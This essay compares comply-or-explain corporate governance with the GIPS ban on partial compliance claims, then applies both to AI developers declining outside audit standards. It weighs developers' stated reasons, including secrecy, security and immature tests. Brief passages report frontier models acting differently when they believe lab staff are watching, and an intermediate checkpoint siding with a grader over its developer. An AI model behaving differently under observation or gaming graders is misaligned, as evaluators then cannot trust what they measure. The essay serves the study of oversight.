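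The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) included a Code of Best Practice for boards. Companies could choose whether to follow the code, but the London Stock Exchange planned to require them to state in their annual reports whether they did, and to "give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". A company that ignored this duty could face public censure. Auditors would review the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively, and point out any departure the company had failed to disclose.

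The committee thought this would work better than a law. A law would set a minimum, and boards might meet that minimum and ignore the law's purpose. A voluntary code could describe best practice, because shareholders would press companies to adopt it, and smaller companies that couldn't yet comply could say why. The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies didn't back the code. Nearly all companies did at least make the statement. A 1994 monitoring exercise found only one of 631 companies without it, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Code of Best Practice compliance implementation and monitoring*.

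### How a company reports a departure today

The current UK Corporate Governance Code has broad principles that every company should apply and more specific provisions that companies may depart from. Provision 19, for example, says that a chair should leave within nine years of joining the board. A company may keep its chair for an eleventh year if it explains the decision in its annual report.

The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) sets out what a company should say when it does not comply with a provision. The company should name the provision, give the background, describe its alternative arrangement and argue for it convincingly. If it is keeping a long-serving chair, for example, it should say why a new one might not do the job as well. It should also discuss the risks and how the board is reducing them, and say whether and when it expects to comply.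 The explanation should be in plain language.

Many companies write much less. The guidance criticises one explanation for offering little more than the claim that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". It also objects to companies that claim to have complied "except as set out below" and leave readers to search the report for the exceptions. The FRC found several companies that reported full compliance when they had clearly departed from a provision.

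Shareholders decide whether an explanation is good enough. They can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. The FRC reads a sample of reports each year and publicly criticises weak explanations, but it leaves the judgment of each company to investors. The European Commission once suggested that regulators should judge explanations instead, an idea that CFA Institute's *To Comply or Not to Comply* (2012) opposed as a loss of shareholder rights. The EU's later AI Act does use a regulator, the Commission, to assess a developer's "alternative adequate means".

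### What companies wrote when they departed

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, tested whether the system worked. They read the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked each report against eight provisions, including one that non-executive directors (those who don't manage the company) make up at least a third of the board. This gave them 10,288 observations of whether a company had complied with a provision.

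Companies complied in 84.7% of cases. The compliance rate rose from 76.7% at the start to 91.4% at the end, and the share of companies departing from at least one provision fell from more than 90% to 44%.

Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the code, although it required one. Arcot and colleagues sorted the rest by whether the company mentioned specific, verifiable circumstances. They counted GlaxoSmithKline's 2002 explanation as specific because it said that it gave directors longer contracts than the code recommended partly to protect its intellectual property. They did not count Reuters's 1999 statement that it had no senior independent director because it considered one "to be unnecessary at present". Roughly two in ten departures had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one. The researchers didn't ask whether the specific reasons made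 business sense, so the share with genuine explanations may be even lower.

Shareholders didn't seem to mind poor explanations. Companies rarely improved them, and most repeated them each year until they switched to full compliance. The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and explained itself badly or not at all. Investors apparently didn't complain while business was good. They started to enforce the code only after they had lost money, and Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005, after a string of profit warnings.

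Investors may have been missing useful information in companies' explanations for not complying. Companies that complied fully or explained themselves specifically returned about 5% a year more than those with vague or missing explanations. Arcot and colleagues suggest that a bad explanation can be a sign of a badly run company. The period was short and included the end of the technology boom, so the size of the gap may not mean much.

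The FRC's recent reviews show that companies have become better at identifying where they depart from the code. In its sample of 100 companies in 2026, nearly all that departed from the code identified the provision, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026). The quality of their explanations still varies. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) describes a company that skipped the code's periodic outside review of its board and said only that an anonymous internal questionnaire was sufficient. It didn't say when it had last had an outside review, why it had skipped this one or what the questionnaire found.

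The number of companies reporting a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 25 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a provision on executives' pensions, which used to produce many departures and produced only three in 2025. But when the FRC (2026) launched its guidance, it acknowledged that companies and investors had become suspicious of departures, and that some companies therefore declared full compliance in boilerplate language even when another arrangement would have suited them better. The Cadbury Committee had expected a law to produce similar box-ticking.

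In November 2026 the number rose to 39, in the first reports under a revised code. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) presents this as companies using the code's flexibility, but repeats that their explanations need to improve.

Defenders of comply or explain have two replies to the complaint about boilerplate. One is that the problem is small. *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) cites a survey by the accountants Grant Thornton in which FTSE 350 companies met 96% of the provisions that applied to them. Every company that departed from a provision gave some explanation, and two thirds gave a reasonably detailed one. The guidance concludes that it would be hard to justify the cost of formal regulation to close the last four percentage points. The argument is weak if the few departures are at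 the companies that most need outside scrutiny, as Morrison's case suggests they can be.

The better defence of a flexible code is that it can set higher standards. According to *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015), the FRC's chairman, Win Bischoff, said in a speech that it allowed "more demanding standards than can be done through hard rules". Arcot and colleagues' figures give this some support. Over the period they studied, the share of companies that kept directors' contracts to the recommended length of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%, although any of them could have explained why they didn't. The researchers still wanted to make some provisions compulsory, such as the minimum share of non-executive directors. More than 95% of companies already complied with that provision, and those that didn't were more likely to give no reason than a specific one.

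### The ban on partial claims in investment reporting

An investment firm can mislead clients without stating anything false, by showing them only the accounts that did well. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are meant to prevent this. CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, sponsored the first edition in 1999. Its current edition, *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019), requires a firm to group all the fee-paying accounts it manages at its own discretion by strategy and report each group's average return, weighted by account size. The firm must also make every reasonable effort to give the report to all prospective clients, and may not choose who gets one.

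Firms adopt GIPS voluntarily, but a firm can't comply for only one fund or strategy. If it misses any applicable requirement, it may not say that it is "in compliance with the Global Investment Performance Standards except for..." or otherwise suggest partial compliance. The next provision prohibits firms from describing their calculation method as "in accordance," "in compliance," or "consistent" with the standards, or making "similar statements."

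CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Handbook for Firms* (2021) says that the ban on noncompliant firms calling their calculations consistent with GIPS is meant "to avoid any confusion", since compliance involves more than a method of calculation. If a firm calculated the return on only its best account exactly as GIPS requires, it could truthfully call the calculation consistent with GIPS. Many clients would then conclude that the firm followed the standards, even though it had skipped the rules against picking the best account, which protect clients most. Under a similar rule for project finance, JPMorgan probably couldn't have said that its in-house standards would stay aligned with the Equator Principles.

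Software vendors can't comply with GIPS because they don't manage money. The handbook lets a vendor say that its system satisfies the standards' calculation requirements, if that is true, but not that the system complies with GIPS or makes its users compliant.

A firm can also hire an independent verifier to test whether its policies for grouping accounts and for calculating, presenting and distributing results are designed in compliance with GIPS and have been put into practice across the whole business. Verification gives no assurance about any particular return, but a firm can pay for a separate performance examination of one fund or group of accounts.

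CFA Institute strongly recommends verification but doesn't require it. A firm can claim full compliance with the GIPS standards without any outside check, as long as it notifies CFA Institute and renews the notice every year. This gap is odd, given how strict the standards are about wording. CFA Institute encourages regulators to consider acting against firms that claim compliance falsely. It also owns the GIPS trademark, which probably gives it some leverage over firms that misuse the name.

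### One developer under both sets of rules

Suppose an AI audit standard has ten requirements. Requirement 4 gives evaluators 20 business days with a version of the model that has no safety filters, and requirement 7 lets them publish their findings without the developer's approval. A developer rejects requirement 7 but meets the other nine.

Under comply or explain, the developer would have to disclose this. A good statement might read:

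> In 2026 we met every requirement of the standard except requirement 7, which lets evaluators publish without our approval. We approved all three evaluation reports before publication because the evaluators had seen unreleased model designs. This creates a risk that we suppress an unfavourable finding. To reduce it, an independent director reviews every change we request, and evaluators may tell the public that we requested one. We will meet requirement 7 from July 2027, when evaluators will be able to inspect designs in a secure room.

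The regime would forbid the statement "We complied with the standard throughout 2026," but would do little about "We approve reports before publication because we believe this best serves safety." The second statement identifies the departure and gives a reason, but any developer could give the same reason in any year. In Arcot and colleagues' sample, six in ten departures had unconvincing explanations, and this would have been one of them.

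Whether a developer gave a good explanation for not complying or an empty one would depend on who was reading it. Shareholders can vote directors out, but evaluators and the public have no vote at an AI company. Morrison's investors also waited for bad results before they acted, and waiting for visible harm is much worse when the standard covers dangerous capabilities.

Under rules modelled on GIPS, the developer could describe what it did but get no credit from the standard's name:

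> Outside evaluators had 20 business days with a version of our model that had no safety filters. We approve their reports before publication.

The developer couldn't say "We comply with the standard except for its publication terms" or "Our access terms are consistent with the standard," even though both statements are true. A comply-or-explain rule would require it to say something close to the first.

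A weakness of the GIPS approach is that it doesn't require a firm outside the standards to list the requirements it doesn't meet. The developer could drop its second sentence, and a reader who had never seen the standard wouldn't know anything was missing. Rules for AI audits could combine the two regimes by requiring the developer to begin with "We do not comply with the standard" and then list and explain each departure. Readers would learn about the departures without getting the impression that the developer nearly complies.

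### The cost of all or nothing

The obvious objection to the GIPS ban is that it discourages partial improvement. A firm that fixes nine failings out of ten still can't mention the standards to clients, so it gets no more marketing benefit than a firm that fixed none. In the handbook's example, a firm founded in 2013 wants to claim compliance from 2020 but can only produce compliant records from the start of 2017, so it has to wait until it has five years of them. A two-year-old firm could make the claim with two years of compliant records.

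The difference has a plausible reason, although it looks unfair. The younger firm is showing its whole history, while the older firm would be showing four years out of seven, and clients couldn't tell whether the missing three were bad. Nobody appears to have measured how many firms the ban deters from improving, and published criticism of it is hard to find. If the ban did much harm, it might have drawn more complaints, although firms that gave up on GIPS have little reason to write about it.

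CFA Institute's main defence of refusing exceptions is that they would cause confusion. A claim of compliance helps clients compare firms only if it means the same thing at each of them. CFA Institute has also shown that a standard can adapt without allowing exceptions. When managers of pooled funds and alternative investments found that the rules suited them poorly, it consulted publicly and rewrote the rules for the 2020 edition. It also wrote separate provisions for asset owners, which had struggled to see how rules written for investment firms applied to them. Requirements that don't apply to a firm don't count against its claim of compliance.

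A standard can also reward partial progress by having several levels, each of which a company must meet in full. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would allow this, since a developer could truthfully claim an audit at the first level without implying anything about the second. Similarly, xAI could sign one chapter of the EU Code without claiming the others. Levels would help the developer in the example only if the standard's drafters were willing to define one without publication rights. If they think an audit means little when the company can block the report, they should refuse, and the developer should not get the label.

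## The reasons developers give, and how well each holds up

No comply-or-explain rule requires AI developers to write down their reasons for departing from a standard, so outsiders have to piece them together from press statements, reports of private negotiations and the notes attached to redacted documents. No developer has publicly refused AEF-1, so most of the reasons are for declining particular terms, such as deep access or freedom to publish. Commentators have sometimes made the case for declining better than the companies have.

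### Trade secrets

A trade secret in AI can be as simple as the fact that a new training method worked. Knowing this might save a rival lab months of experiments, and a non-disclosure agreement can't make an evaluator forget it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another. Deeper access adds to the risk, because an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can use them to work out details of its size and design.

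Anthropic relied on this reason when it redacted METR's November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts' interpretations are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, so the public probably lost more from these redactions than it would have if the evidence had clearly pointed one way.

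Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Questions that a developer sees may end up in its next model's training data, and the model could then score well without being any safer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had long relied on contracts and on systems that don't log the questions. In August 2026, Google and AVERI piloted a method that depends less on trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Double Blind Evals*.

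The method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, so a customer can tell whether the machine is running the agreed program. The computer's owner would need the chip maker's help to cheat.

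An enclave on its own protects one customer from the company that owns the computer. A double-blind test must also protect two customers from each other, which is harder because each brings code that it doesn't want the other to read. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts. Software then confirms that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The test goes as follows:

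1. One side starts the enclave. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the real model weights and the evaluator uploads the real questions, both encrypted, along with their partly blacked-out code.
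5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

In the pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff graded. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

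Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but that figure comes from measurements Nvidia published in 2023, not from the pilot. They found that the larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

The pilot also fell short of the design in ways that favoured Google. Rewriting the model's software using only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's own code stayed in, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google publishes the expected fingerprints for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild a particular version to confirm that it matches. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint report. The scheme depends on the cloud provider having no reason to cheat, but here the provider was Google, the party from which AVERI was hiding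 its questions.

The partners published only the method, not a score, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. The public therefore knows that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed.

Still, this is fast progress. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute that used only public material, including the long-outdated GPT-2. Nobody has yet tried the method across many linked machines, which the largest models need. If it scales, developers will find it hard to argue that secrecy rules out outside testing. The method would help much less with an audit like METR's, where the secrets are in training records and in what staff say.

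For those audits, the better answer is to match access to risk. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which are separate from Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it, which might suit a minor update. AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information about the model, for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune, and might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result. A company could also limit leaks by giving evaluators temporary accounts and logging the files they open.

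Other industries already accept this kind of exposure. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms handle comparably valuable information. Anthropic itself invited in Faculty, which belongs to a consulting group with clients across the economy. The need for secrecy is a good reason to negotiate what evaluators can see and publish, but a poor reason to exclude them.

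### Security

A small nonprofit is an easier target than a large company, and criminals would want the models without safety filters that some evaluators use. The best evidence for this worry is METR's disclosure of its two security incidents (METR, 2026).

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, through a dashboard that an AI had largely written. A bug silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, got an agent's credential by asking for it, and used public models for three weeks, spending roughly $600,000 of credit that the developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice because it was used to heavy usage and odd error messages.

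In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff, possibly to get access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold only data from public models but also held some sensitive outputs from non-public ones. An independent security researcher reported the exposure, and METR found no sign that the attackers had noticed it.

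METR's written precautions were already good. In February it described giving unreleased models animal codenames, letting only the people on an evaluation see a model's answers, and training new staff with mock questioning. The March theft happened a few weeks later on a machine outside those controls, so a developer could fairly say that an evaluator's policies don't guarantee its security. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

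Neither incident involved model weights. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a developer handed over a frontier model's weights so that an outsider could protect its test questions. Evaluators can usually work through the developer's own systems, so a break-in at the evaluator's office would expose less. Companies also hire security firms to attack their defences, and those firms learn the weaknesses a thief would want to know. The risk is therefore a reason for on-site work and minimum security rules for evaluators, which the EU Code already requires.

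### Immature tests

A bad test can do harm by reassuring people about a dangerous model or by frightening them about a harmless one. A developer could reasonably hesitate to commit to a standard that gives weight to such tests.

Evaluators mostly agree about the weakness. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was becoming more difficult to measure the abilities that matter for AI research. In August Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. With AI lab employees, their answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, so evaluators have lost a way of spotting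 the problem. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The experts also disagree about remedies. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that such sampling won't reveal new problems before they happen. Some tests are also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator says that to test responsibly whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. They would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could search the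 open internet for new flaws instead.

Developers who give this reason rely on the same immature science to decide that their models are safe. In its May 2026 review, METR, an outside evaluator, criticised Anthropic's staff survey partly because it found that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". A company that considers outside tests too crude to publish cannot reasonably use its own to justify a release. Companies also quote test scores freely when they launch models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of marketing.

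Checking a company's conduct requires less new science than testing its models. An auditor can establish whether managers followed their own release rule without knowing how to measure scheming. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. AEF-1 and STREAM suit an immature field because they mostly require evaluators and developers to explain what they tested and how. The argument that the science is immature is strongest against requirements like the FRONTIER Act's duty to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks.

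### Too few evaluators

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months this year, more than five times the $13.6 million in contributions it received in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

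More money hasn't fixed the shortage quickly. METR struggled to hire researchers despite its funding, according to its chief executive, Beth Barnes. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR advertised salaries as high as $503,000. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire audit at their lowest level to cost about the same amount.

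In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that big banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that measure, nobody could fully audit a large developer today.

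A partial audit can still find a lot. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But because qualified auditors are scarce, a rule requiring deep audits of every model starting next month would lead to either a backlog or audits by unqualified people. Standards can address this by phasing in deadlines and starting with the riskiest models, and the EU Code excuses signatories that search properly for a qualified auditor and find none.

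Developers also contribute to the shortage of auditors by hiring from the same small pool of people. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, which will require every large developer to find an auditor each year, so neither seems to think the shortage will make that impossible by 2028.

### Doubts about evaluators' neutrality

In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration accused the movement of promoting "doom", and that critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Some people then singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for their ties to the movement.

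Critics also accuse the same evaluators of being too close to the companies, and some White House officials and AI executives share that view, Curi reports. METR therefore faces accusations of both wanting to stop AI and being friends with the people who build it. Both could be true, since someone could exaggerate the risks of AI in general and still go easy on a particular lab, but they call for different remedies.

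Some auditors do have personal ties to developers. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replies that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably fail the independence test for accountants, which generally excludes anyone who has lived with or dated the people under audit. Embedding auditors at developers could create more ties. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

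The claims about money are weaker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a widely read post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, who alleged that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify this. Coefficient Giving's chief executive said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, though that doesn't rule out every version of the claim. METR names neither organisation among its supporters, but says it has many others it doesn't name.

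METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as any donation made by their employees or at their employees' direction. It does accept free use of models, which is a larger benefit than the phrase "free tokens" suggests. In March, a thief used a single credential to run up hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of usage.

AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models. The alternatives tend to look worse. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would give the job to competitors. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work. A developer is inconsistent if it rejects a nonprofit over its staff's friendships and then hires a firm it does business with.

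#### Who should pay

Auditors can be paid by the company under audit, donors, an industry-wide fund, or the government. Brundage has suggested a variant in which the company pays but doesn't choose the auditor. His own organisation, AVERI, takes no cash from frontier developers, though it accepts free credits from six technology companies. It charged nothing for the Gemini test. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be best in the long run, and that it was paying Accenture itself because the work was urgent.

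An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the payment rule can matter. Gujarat required certain factories to commission a pollution audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 factories, run with the state regulator. The researchers left 240 factories under the old system and assigned auditors at random to the other 233. They paid these auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings.

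Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had recorded readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories they audited then cut emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

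The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone. Repeat measurements were important to the result, and for many AI risks nobody can reliably repeat a measurement. Random assignment is also less useful with a handful of evaluators than with dozens of audit firms. But if auditors under commercial pressure misreported something that another visitor could measure the next week, there is little reason to expect more accurate reports where nobody can check. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did.

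### Legal exposure

Publicly adopting a standard can create a liability that staying silent doesn't. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. People suing the company can also seek an auditor's critical report through the courts. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to do the work privately and promise nothing. This argument is subtler than Meta's complaint about legal uncertainty in the EU Code. It is also consistent with the behavior of the American banks that left the Equator Principles but said they would go on applying them.

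Drafters can reduce this risk by stating, as the Equator Principles do, that a standard creates no rights or liabilities. A legislature could also protect companies that disclose audit findings in good faith. Anthropic already withholds legally privileged documents from METR, which seems fair. But a company might claim privilege over material that is only embarrassing, and Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be "political and commercial" rather than technical.

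OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted similar legal exposure elsewhere. Besides the Illinois law, both endorsed two California bills on independent verification and the registration of AI auditors, although OpenAI formally endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. Legal risk seems to worry these companies less when a law imposes it on their competitors too.

### Delay in a competitive market

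During each week of testing before a release, customers may choose a rival's model. If only one company waits, it loses business while a less careful company's model reaches the public anyway. Long evaluations also tie up the staff who supervise them. Developers have mostly responded by keeping tests short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed the EU Code, which suggests at least 20 business days.

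The evaluator Apollo wants outsiders to assess models during training, which would not delay a release. They would test intermediate versions, examine the training data, and review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it.

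Early tests may also catch problems that later ones miss. Apollo tested intermediate versions from an OpenAI training run that included no safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version, according to MINT Research. A company might train such behaviour away before release without fixing its cause, and a test of the final model wouldn't show that the behaviour had ever existed.

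Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers adopted the idea. The proposal also replaces the problem of delay with one of secrecy, because training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A company can reasonably object to late testing because it causes delay, or to early testing because it exposes secrets, but accepting both objections leaves no stage at which outsiders could test.

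### Amending a standard or rejecting it

A company's concern is a reason to amend a standard if some change would address it and still let outsiders discover something unwelcome to the company. A company has grounds to reject a standard outright only when no such change exists, which could happen if the standard required developers to hand over their weights or to display a safety certificate that no available test could justify. AEF-1 and STREAM require neither. All seven reasons can justify amendments, but a company with something to hide could give any of them just as easily.

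| Reason | Amendment that would meet it | Unstated motive that would explain the refusal equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Sealed testing; a neutral referee for disputed redactions | Hiding a bad result |
| Security | Work on the developer's own systems; minimum security for evaluators | Keeping unfiltered models from people who would find out what they can do |
| Immature tests | Published methods and margins of error; audits of conduct | Avoiding scores that customers could compare |
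| Too few evaluators | Phased deadlines, with the riskiest models first | Gaining from a shortage that leaves models untested |
| Neutrality | Disclosure of past and prospective jobs; payment without selection | Wanting an auditor who is easier to manage |
| Legal exposure | Protection for findings disclosed in good faith | Keeping evidence of negligence off paper |
| Delay | Testing during training; one start date for all developers | Reaching the market first |

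Outsiders cannot know a company's actual reasons for declining a standard. But if an objection names a specific clause, the drafters can try to revise it. METR and Anthropic agreed on a rule that lets METR publicly question redactions, which they would not have needed if either had simply refused. Meta's post about the EU Code named no particular measure, so the drafters could not have amended the text to satisfy the company.

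## When a claim to share a standard's aims can be believed

A developer that declines an audit standard often says it still supports outside scrutiny. Its stated reason for declining rarely settles whether to believe this, since a company with something to hide could give the same reason. Economists have studied a similar problem since around 1980, in which a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller decides what to reveal. Their results help show how much outsiders can learn about a developer from its refusal and what the developer could do afterwards to be believed.

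### Why silence can count as bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can verify them or because the law punishes false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer will assume that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. Sanford Grossman reached much the same result that year.

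For example, suppose five developers know that they would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on an outside audit. Publishing a score is free, and the public knows the five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, the public assumes each developer would score the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and the public can infer that it has the lowest score.

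Companies may volunteer for a cheap and sound audit because declining it would in effect be admitting that they expected to do badly. Dranove and Jin (2010) call this "unraveling" in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. If it always happened, almost every company would volunteer and nobody would need a law requiring audits.

### When silence means less

The result depends on several strong assumptions, and Dranove and Jin describe many markets where they fail. They fail most obviously when publishing a score is itself a burden to the developer. Suppose that in the example this burden equals a loss of 25 points. The developers on 90 and 70 still publish, but the one on 50 no longer does, because the silent group averages 30 and publishing would gain it only 20 points. The public can't distinguish a middling developer from the worst one. In AI, the auditor's fee matters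 less than the secrets and time a company may lose in an audit, and only the company knows how large those losses are.

The standard may also be flawed. The argument assumes a single scale of quality that everyone accepts, but a developer could protect its model weights very well and treat outside testers badly. If a standard measures the wrong things, a good developer may decline it, just as a good school might ignore a badly designed ranking. Dranove and Jin also cite research in which disclosure breaks down because nobody is sure what a certificate means.

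Audiences may also fail to draw conclusions when a company or professional withholds information. Restaurants have usually kept their hygiene reports private until a law made them publish, because few diners ask for them. Patients may still believe their own doctors are above average when those doctors publish nothing. Most people who use a chatbot have presumably never heard of AEF-1, so a developer loses no customers by ignoring it. Regulators, journalists and large business customers pay more attention, but even they can draw conclusions only about standards they know.

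Some very good sellers also don't disclose their quality. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while fairly well-rated ones did so to stand out from the rest. JPMorgan's statement that its own experts made the Equator Principles unnecessary could have come from a bank with similarly high standards, or from one that had tired of the reporting.

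Two further reasons for silence seem especially relevant to AI. First, a company may not want to spread bad news about its whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others. A developer with unusually good safety evidence might worry that publishing it would remind customers of the dangers. Second, a company may not know its own quality. A developer that never tested for some danger has nothing to disclose, and one that found the danger can pretend it never tested. Forcing companies to publish can make this worse, since a drug company that must disclose every study of side effects has a reason to run fewer of them.

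### A refusal in numbers

How much we can infer from a refusal depends on how often good developers refuse. The invented figures below show which facts matter.

Suppose there are 200 developers, half with strong safety practices and half with weak ones. When a new standard appears, 80% of the strong developers and 30% of the weak ones adopt it, so 20 strong and 70 weak developers refuse. Before the standard existed, an outsider would have given any developer a 50% chance of being strong. For a developer that refuses, the chance falls to 20 in 90, or 22%.

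Now suppose the standard exposes trade secrets, and this leads 60% of the strong developers to refuse it instead of 20%. The refusers are now 60 strong and 70 weak developers, so a refuser has a 46% chance of being strong, only slightly lower than before it refused. Refusal is strong evidence of weakness in the first case but almost no evidence in the second, and an outsider who doesn't know how seriously strong developers take the secrecy problem can't tell which case applies.

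If every refuser says it fully shares the standard's aims, the chance stays at 46%. It would also stay there if only a third of them said so, as long as strong and weak developers said it equally often. The statement is evidence that a developer is strong only to the extent that strong developers are more likely than weak ones to make it.

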